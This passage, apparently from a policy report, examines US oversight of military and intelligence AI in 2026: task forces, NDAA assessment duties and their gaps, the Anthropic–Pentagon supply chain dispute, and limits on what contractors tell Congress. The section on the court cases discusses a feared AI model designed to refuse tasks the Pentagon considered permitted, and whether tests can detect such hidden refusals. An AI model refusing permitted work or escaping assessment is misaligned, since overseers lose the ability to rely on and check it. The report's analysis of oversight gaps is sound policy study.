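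The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or on 12 February if it began when the force formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

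None of this creates a required approval step. Trump's post creating the force, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), assigns it to coordinate federal work and the government's contacts with companies and the public. Press accounts of the charter describe reviews and recommendations but mention no authority to approve or halt a model, or to inspect or halt a secret programme. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the force would treat industry as mainly responsible for managing AI's risks.

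Its leaders do have powers of their own. Michael, for example, could refuse to let the launcher-hunting drone enter formal development, but his authority to do so comes from his Pentagon job. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies. Clayton supervises the intelligence agencies, so he is well placed to look into the surveillance model, but he also has an interest in what those agencies achieve with it.

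The task force may have trouble agreeing on anything ambitious. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force had to reconcile fiercely divided factions in Trump's Cabinet. Clayton has argued that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to McMahon's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Kupor wants companies to test their products before release. He also says the government should be able to check their safety claims itself, perhaps with help from independent auditors, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

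At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission the president's science advisory council, which Sacks co-chairs, to study AI risks. It also planned a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems, and a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

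The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, partly to act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it will organise investigations and court cases involving AI, and can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. On 3 December the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the September accord. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

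The audits and the warning system could also miss faults that appear only in an intelligence agency's adapted version, unless agencies had to report their incidents too.

### Rules that one president can cancel

NSM-25 lasted just over 19 months. Trump ended it with a single sentence and needed no one's consent. A later president could do the same to NSPM-11. The Super Intelligence Force is even easier to end, since Wiles can let it expire after 120 days. She can also extend its work or move its functions to another agency.

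Secret systems can take longer than that to build. If the agency in the example had started work on its surveillance model in January 2025 and deployed it in July 2026, its staff might have begun a risk assessment that no presidential rule required them to finish.

Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence laws, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the means of holding officials accountable. A president who wanted weaker rules would then have to persuade Congress to change the law, or openly break it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a related complaint that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

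## What has Congress required of military and intelligence AI?

Congress has put some AI duties into law, so a president cannot cancel them alone. Most are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act created several new bodies inside the Pentagon. The two that matter most for overseeing AI are a committee of senior leaders who plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, and a team of technology officials who assess the AI the department already uses. The act gives neither body the power to stop a project.

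### A committee to plan for AGI

Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, according to AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Other members include the armed services' seconds-in-command, the under secretaries for research, acquisition and intelligence, the comptroller, and the chief digital and AI officer.

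The list does not include the general counsel, the director of operational test and evaluation, or the under secretary for policy, who must agree at both reviews of an autonomous weapon. The secretary may add them, as well as representatives of defence innovation centres, which could bring in people from companies or universities. The law reserves no seat for any other department. The members Congress named include many people who buy and use AI but few whose main job is to look for problems with it.

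The committee's first task is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, and for reducing their risks. Congress included systems that "approach or achieve" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The committee must also:

- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, including AI agents, new chips and the infrastructure to run them
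- assess how adversaries might use AI, whether they are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, including whether people could override it
- draft a strategy with ethical, policy and technical limits, measurable goals, and estimates of the money and staff required

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to the defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, but may put the rest in a classified annex. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

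### What changed from Senator Rounds's bill

Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, first proposed the committee in a separate bill. *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025) called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and gave it the same chairs, reporting date and end date. Congress dropped "general intelligence" from the name and widened the remit to include other kinds of advanced AI.

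Congress also gave the committee more responsibility for controlling AI than Rounds had proposed. Rounds asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" within a strategy for adopting AGI. The final law calls for a strategy that covers governance and oversight as well as adoption, and adds technical limits, the prevention of misuse and human override. It also requires quarterly meetings, whereas Rounds set no minimum. Rounds wanted the committee to consider new ways to pay for AGI, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees, but the law calls only for "broad resource requirements".

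*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that the law dropped Rounds's definition of AGI without replacing it. Rounds had defined AGI as systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, which requires a system to match people at any task. A model that writes intrusion software better than any human expert but cannot manage a warehouse might meet Rounds's definition but would fail IBM's.

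Leaving AGI undefined does limited harm, because the committee must plan for systems beyond the existing ones whether or not anyone calls them AGI. But which systems count as "more advanced than any existing" changes as AI advances. If the committee spends the autumn on a policy for models that can run a cyber operation unaided, and a company releases one in December, that model no longer fits that description. The separate strategy on "advanced or general purpose" AI would still have to cover it.

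### A team to assess the AI already in use

Section 1533 created a cross-functional team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to assess AI models. Its members come mainly from the offices that run technology and buy equipment for the armed services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which direct military operations.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the team's duties. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules on documenting how developers made a model. It must also write guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon is considering, match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use, and develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses.

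That process could become a real approval requirement, under which an office might need consent before using a report-writing model to plan an intrusion. But Congress did not specify who would give consent, what evidence they would need or which uses would require it. It also set no minimum performance standard. Basumallik and colleagues think this omission is partly sensible, because Congress would struggle to update a number in a statute, but they argue that Congress should have explained terms such as "governance structures".

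| Due | What the Pentagon must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Create the steering committee | 1535 |
| 1 June 2026 | Create the assessment team | 1533 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on AI in particular fields, such as logistics | 1533 |
| 31 January 2027 | Send Congress the steering committee's report | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework and governance structure | 1533 |
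| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all "major" AI systems | 1533 |

The steering committee will disband the day before the first assessments are due, so its members, who are planning for future AI, may never see the full results for current systems. The assessment team will operate until the end of 2030. Another Pentagon office must then take over its work and report to the defence committees annually for three years.

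### How a secret model with 40 users could escape assessment

The Pentagon has to assess only "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must pass three tests:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm.
2. At least 500 people in the Department of Defense use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other work.

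A system that passes all three still does not count if the Pentagon uses it only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed it for operations.

Suppose 40 officers use the model from the earlier example, which plans intrusions into foreign computer networks. It easily passes the first test, because an enemy who altered its maps could send an attack into a hospital, and it passes the third because it plans military operations. But it has 460 fewer users than the second test requires, so section 1533 does not require anyone to assess it. Its managers need no waiver, and the section does not require them to tell Congress that the model fell below the threshold.

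Up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, by September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is clearly enough users to require an assessment by the Pentagon if the platform also passes the first test, though many of them may be using it for routine tasks such as writing emails.

Secrecy widens the gap. Need-to-know rules and compartments are meant to limit the number of users, so the more tightly the Pentagon restricts a system, the less likely it is to reach 500 users. Autonomy can have the same effect. If one operator supervises a thousand drones, the system that controls them may have only a few dozen users a year.

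How to count users is also open to argument. The law does not specify whether a commander who reads the model's plans is a user, or only the officer who types the request. Only users "of the Department" count, so a model shared by 300 military officers and 400 CIA officers would still fall short. If the model were a component of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform with more than 50,000 users, officials could treat the two as one major system or treat the model as separate.

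The research exclusion matters most for models that the Pentagon builds itself. In May 2026, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described plans for national computing centres that would train the largest AI models on classified data. As chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley also leads the assessment team. Section 1533 would not require an assessment while the Pentagon trained and tested one of these models. Even after deployment, the duty would begin only when the model met the tests for a major system, so the assessment would come after people had started to rely on it.

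Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress had to exclude some systems. The Pentagon has hundreds of AI projects, and a team that had to study all of them, down to every scheduling tool, would probably study none well. But they warn that the excluded systems may be the most powerful and the hardest to monitor. The number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do, so they want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess small and experimental systems.

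Section 1533 does not prevent the Pentagon from assessing the 40-user model voluntarily. Section 1512 of the same act requires a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI, covering dangers such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service. That policy should apply to the model, but protecting the model from hackers would not ensure that it picks the right network.

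### Deadlines slower than the models

The framework is due almost a year and a half after the act became law, and the assessments are due two years after. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year.

Suppose a military command installs a new model in January 2026 and replaces it every four months. When the team finishes the framework in June 2027, the command will be using its fifth model and will have retired four that nobody had to assess. If the Pentagon assesses the sixth model by the January 2028 deadline, the command will replace that model with the seventh the same month. The law requires the framework to include "time periods for validating" models but does not set those periods. The team could use them to require a new assessment with each replacement.

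Adoption has moved much faster than these deadlines. Stanley estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before Hegseth launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. By May 2026 the platform had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Trump's June memorandum gave officials until 3 October to speed up purchasing, eight months before the guidelines for assessing the purchases are due.

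Allowing the team time may make sense because a hurried framework could require tests that are easy to run but reveal little, and because Congress sometimes sets deadlines that agencies cannot meet. The team may also finish early. The law requires the team to set out how the Pentagon can use other agencies' assessments, which would keep the Pentagon from having to repeat every test.

### Has the Pentagon complied?

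By 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the steering committee existed or had met. No public evidence of a meeting appears to have emerged by early December, eight months after the deadline. The committee may well be meeting in private, because section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce its creation or meetings. It could hold four quarterly meetings before its report is due if it began on time, but might hold only two if it began in October.

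Stanley's statement to a House Armed Services subcommittee, dated 14 May, mentions neither the steering committee, of which he is a member by law, nor the team he leads. The deadline for the committee had passed six weeks earlier, and the team was due in less than three weeks. The statement was a general account of the Pentagon's AI work, so the omission does not prove that anything was late, but the statement did mention more than a dozen AI projects.

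In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

The defence committees should know more about the assessment team than the public does, because the defence secretary must brief them within 30 days of completing each of the four steps in section 1533, beginning with the team's creation. Missing a step's deadline also delays the briefing, so if the Pentagon finishes the framework in December 2027 instead of June, the briefing can wait until January 2028. The law also requires a briefing on the Pentagon's "status" in carrying out the section, but this need not include any system's test results, so a committee that wants them will have to ask.

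At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, asked about the steering committee. He wrote to Hegseth on 3 March 2026 to request a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggests six subjects for the committee. They include whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly and give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centres from their power use, cooling and chip purchases.

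The questions are good, but none of the six subjects covers how the Pentagon will supervise its own models, so the legislator's letter can keep the committee busy without making it cautious.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

The 2026 act also contains that year's intelligence authorisation, which has four sections on AI. Because these sections are statutory, they stayed in force when President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's safeguards in June.

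Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove products of the Chinese company DeepSeek from their systems.

The other two sections cover how the agencies use AI. Section 6602 requires officials to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse, and to adopt policies and contract terms that make sharing possible. Each agency must also track qualities such as the safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness of the AI it buys or builds, according to Kraus. Section 6603 covers publicly available models on classified networks and calls for testing standards for common uses of AI.

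These duties would help the inspector general in the earlier example, who was examining the model that ranks people for surveillance. She could ask the agency for its records on the model's fairness and lawfulness, and if it had none, she could point to a law it had broken. The testing standards might help her less. Ranking documents by relevance is a common use, but ranking people as possible spies may not be, so the agency could argue that no standard applied.

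Sharing also carries a risk. If the agency gave the model to another agency that tracks drug smugglers, the second agency would receive a tool that nobody had tested on smugglers. It would need to run its own tests, even though avoiding duplicated work is one of the main reasons to share.

Intelligence rules and military rules may also become harder to keep separate. Stanley told the subcommittee that two of his projects, Open Arsenal and Project GRANT, are removing barriers between military and intelligence data. A model that uses both kinds of data could fall under section 1533 in one office and section 6602 in another, with different committees of Congress overseeing each.

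### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could close some of these gaps in the next defence act, but progress has been slow. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, after 14 hours of debate and about 900 amendments, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). Democratic support then fell away, and the full House narrowly passed the bill on 22 July. *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill* (Güngör, 2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, with a party breakdown that adds up to 216, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206.

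The Senate had already stalled on 14 July, when its leaders got only 50 of the 60 votes they needed to begin debate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the bill.

Apart from its rules on autonomous weapons, the House bill's most useful AI provision for overseers would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk, the programme would identify, track, analyse and fix problems in the development, testing, purchase, deployment and operation of AI across the Pentagon. It would therefore cover systems that section 1533 leaves out while they are still in testing. If engineers found during a trial that the 40-user model sometimes chose the wrong network, they could report it through the programme. But the programme would depend on people noticing and reporting faults, and 40 users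 who trust a model may report very few.

The drafts also contain provisions on deploying AI agents quickly and at scale and on increasing competition among AI suppliers, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

A proposed amendment to the House bill would have gone much further on AGI by giving the chief digital and AI officer a permanent AGI Preparedness Initiative (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The initiative would have defined different levels of AGI, run war games and planned the government's response to a crisis. It would also have studied whether the Pentagon should run its own centralised, highly secure project to build AGI, and who would command it.

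Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed the amendment in June. It would require measurable benchmarks, an explanation for each benchmark the office misses, and minimum qualifications for staff. Section 1535 calls for "measurable goals" from the steering committee but does not require the committee to explain a failure to meet them.

The two chambers were still negotiating a final text on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Legal 500 identified total defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The AI provisions may therefore have to wait for an agreement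 on spending, even though the main disputes had little to do with AI.

A provision can fail even with support in both chambers. Both versions would make it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the House committee's chair doubted the final text would include major reforms. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends in early January, the 2027 bills will lapse and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again. Sections 1533 and 1535 will remain in force either way.

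### Do these duties force preparation, or only reports?

Basumallik and colleagues see reasons to think the steering committee could make the Pentagon prepare. Programmes there compete fiercely for money and leaders' attention, and a deadline from Congress can give a subject higher priority. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. The chairs also have the power to act on what they learn. The deputy secretary can reissue the directive on autonomous weapons and decides whether a novel secret gets its own special access programme, so he could turn a recommendation into an order.

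Congress required very little of the committee beyond meetings and a report. It provided no dedicated staff or money. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members, who already have demanding jobs, will send subordinates who can draft a report that satisfies Congress but cannot settle an argument between the Army and the Navy. The law does not require the Pentagon to adopt the policy the committee writes. After the report, the committee has 11 more months but does not have to produce anything else.

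The Pentagon's own priorities also favor speed over caution. Its January 2026 AI strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to clear obstacles that slow AI down. Kraus concludes that the assessment framework might focus less on safety than the text of section 1533 suggests. Stanley leads both the assessment team and much of the drive to put AI into use, so he has to reconcile safety with speed.

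The sceptics have the better case so far, mainly because neither section includes a penalty for failure. By contrast, section 1509 of the same act limits money for the Pentagon's project to link its command systems until the defence secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. If Congress had put a similar limit in section 1533, a delay in producing that section's framework would have held up some of the Pentagon's money.

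The duties still give legislators dates and documents to ask about, which they did not have before. The report due on 31 January 2027 will be the first that outsiders can judge, at least in part. The committee will have gone beyond forecasting if the report names the official who must agree before the Pentagon trains a powerful model on classified data, and the test results that would make that official refuse.

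## Where else can overseers get information about secret AI systems?

The steering committee's report will be the Pentagon's own account of its work, like most of the notices and briefings Congress gets about secret AI. To check these accounts, overseers need information from people outside the office that runs a system. They can ask the companies that supply models, the government's technical testers, official watchdogs, or employees who have seen something go wrong. Most of these people see only part of a system, and the executive branch can punish, overrule or dismiss many of them.

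### What an auditor needs to check a model

Suppose the launcher-spotting model flags a milk lorry on 14 May, a drone crew destroys the lorry, and an auditor arrives a month later to find out why. She needs these records:

- Test results, broken down by vehicle type and conditions. A false alarm rate of 2 per cent across 9,900 ordinary vehicles could hide the fact that the model had flagged 30 of the 100 tanker lorries among them.
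- The version history, which shows what engineers changed and when. If they installed a new model on 2 May, test results from April describe a model that the crew had stopped using.
- Logs of each use, including the image, the model's output, its instructions and data, and what the operator did next. An operator who approved 40 flags in ten minutes spent an average of 15 seconds on each.
- Incident records, which would show whether other crews had already reported mistakes with tankers.

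The records are much more useful if the auditor can link them. If the log for 14 May doesn't give the model's version number, she can't tell which test results apply. She would also want a copy of that version to run on footage she chooses.

### What a supplier can see

A supplier has some of these records but usually not the logs. Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out that evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

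Once Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic can't read what users type, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each request a risk score that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic's usage policy is a promise in a contract, and the company has no technical way to enforce it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

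Anthropic could therefore tell an auditor how it trained a model, which weaknesses it had found and how one version differed from the next. But the auditor would have to go to the agency to learn what a drone crew asked the model on a particular day, because Anthropic could not tell her.

A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and engineers can update it only by replacing it with a new one. This helps auditors because a version number identifies a fixed model, although the agency can still change the instructions, data and tools around it.

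### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

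Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight, within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. The America First Policy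 Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier having "a private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon has a good point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But the same argument is a reason for Congress to set the limits itself, and Congress had set few. Michael's argument about sabotage was less convincing. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

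On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from sensitive contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

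Hegseth also wrote to congressional committees, because one of the laws he used requires him to notify them. But his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered, so the committees lacked one of the main facts they needed to judge his decision.

Michael's memorandum also faulted Anthropic because its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" in a military operation. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to another software supplier. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models, which would leave them with little to tell a committee.

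### Where the court cases stand

The Pentagon had used two supply chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under one of the laws. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

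The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority thought the company's good intentions did not matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions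 openly and honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority worried about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery, whereas Lin emphasised that the company could not interfere afterwards. Both points need evidence from testing. If the Pentagon's tests can reliably find hidden refusals, the Pentagon has less reason to fear Claude's design. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would be inadequate.

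For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

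Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to do so. If the September ruling stands, suppliers will have less freedom to limit how the Pentagon uses their models. NSPM-11's contract rules also reduce that freedom.

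### What Congress knew about AI in the Iran war

The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude to plan thousands of bombings in Iran in late February, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing and despite the announced ban. They reportedly combined it with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported in early March that the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair, said he did not know enough to tell whether a person approved every strike. "My plate is full already," he said, adding that he was not looking for that kind of detail. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, wanted much more information and promised to push for classified briefings.

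Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was confident that a person always made the decision. He may have been right, but the committee's chair could not confirm it. Both men spoke early in the war, and officials may have told the committee more since then.

Rogers's lack of information was not entirely due to secrecy, since his committee oversees the Pentagon and could have asked for a classified briefing. New reporting duties would do little to inform a chair who did not want the details.

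A strike in southern Iran shows why some legislators wanted targeting logs. Local authorities said a drone hit a girls' school and killed more than 170 people, and US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably involved. NOTUS reports no evidence that AI selected the school. An investigator would need the targeting logs to find out whether it did, and Anthropic would not have them.

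At a hearing with defence officials that week, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that companies had published safety frameworks but Congress had "not yet set any kind of clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations.

### Executive Order 14438

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control on 3 January. On 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), which restricts what contractors may tell Congress.

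According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), the order requires a contractor to immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any congressional request concerning its communications or work with the executive branch, including requests it received before the order. The contractor must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency decides are covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some executive deliberations confidential. Subcontractors have the same duties.

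Agencies must consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey and banning them from future work. Higham (2026) points out in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that these penalties are not automatic.

The order does not define a congressional request, so it could cover a question from a single member as well as a subpoena, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House*. It also lacks a detailed procedure for settling privilege disputes. The White House has no deadline for finishing its review, so it could delay an answer without formally refusing one.

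Suppose that in February 2027, Senate Armed Services Committee staff email the company behind the model that plans network intrusions to ask how often the model chose the wrong network in tests. The company must tell the White House and the Pentagon about the email. The company's own laboratory results may fall outside the withholding rule, which covers communications. But the White House could claim privilege over messages in which Pentagon engineers complained about the model's mistakes.

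The company may lose its contracts if it hands over the messages, but if it withholds them, the committee may subpoena them and accuse the company of contempt. Most companies would probably wait for instructions, which would give the Pentagon time to prepare before the committee learned anything.

The order probably changes less for classified records, because a contractor already needs the government's permission to release them. It could do more harm to informal, unclassified conversations, which often help staff work out what to ask for.

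The White House argues that some congressional leaders have been harassing private companies to get confidential executive information. According to President Trump's order to federal contractors, agencies without this protection would be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors". Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress, but the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* explains that its protection is "far from absolute". The newspaper adds that the order applies to tens of thousands of businesses, most of which presumably never advise the president.

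Representative Jamie Raskin, who is expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee, calls the order "blatantly unlawful". As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on it, and no lawsuit against it appears to be public.

A challenger would probably start with the procurement law on which the order partly rests. That law lets presidents set policies they consider necessary for "economy" or "efficiency" in federal purchasing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*. Keeping information from Congress has little obvious connection with either. The federal appeals court in Washington limited this power in 1996, when it struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because the order conflicted with labour law.

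### What changes in January 2027

Democratic chairs will decide which hearings to hold and will have subpoena powers. In November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, dismissed Democrats' demands for documents because they did not yet control any committee, an argument he won't be able to use after 3 January.

But Scharf has also told agencies to get White House approval before their employees agree to testify, so answers from both the agency and its supplier may go through the same office. The courts could be too slow to help. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after a new Congress had taken office.

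The committees will also have matters other than AI to investigate. Democrats' main targets include government contracts with companies linked to Trump's family, particularly at the Pentagon. A committee may have a better chance of getting information about a model by attaching a condition to the model's funding than by subpoenaing its supplier. Congress could also pass a law requiring suppliers to report faults directly, which an executive order could not override. The Vanguard mentions a Senate bill on incident reports from large AI suppliers, but Trump could veto it.

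### Technical testers

Government testers can learn things about a model that its supplier doesn't know or doesn't want to reveal. Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because it wanted new weapons judged by someone who was not developing them. By law, the director can see any Pentagon data needed for the job and must send an annual report to Congress and the defence secretary at the same time. If the report is classified, the director must also provide an unclassified version.

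The director's staff could give the launcher-spotting model footage its developers had never seen, showing decoys, snow and tanker lorries. They would also watch soldiers use it, because a model that performs well alone may do badly with a tired operator who trusts it too much.

The president can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The defence secretary can weaken the office while leaving the director in place. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number, after a review that he said had found redundant work. In early December, Congress was still considering the Pentagon's proposal to cut the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds. AI needs more of this testing than most weapons do, because results for one version may not apply to its replacement four months later.

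The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for national security risks, and some of its evaluations are classified. Its staff can examine a model, including the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, before agencies install it. But companies take part voluntarily, so a company that disliked CAISI's findings could stop.

CAISI would also need an agency's help to test a model connected to the agency's secret tools. The Commerce Department set up the centre by administrative decision, without a law like the one that protects the testing director's access and reports. Its staff may know a lot about a model but have no direct way to tell the intelligence committees.

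### Watchdogs

Official watchdogs have stronger rights to see records than suppliers do, but each has limits when the records are secret.

| Watchdog | What it can see | Whom it tells | Who can stop or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all the department's records, including classified ones | The defence secretary and Congress | The secretary can block an investigation on certain national security grounds, but the committees must hear about it; the president can dismiss the inspector general |
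| CIA inspector general | The agency's records and staff | The CIA's director and the intelligence committees | The director can block an investigation but must give the committees the reasons within seven days; the president can dismiss the inspector general |
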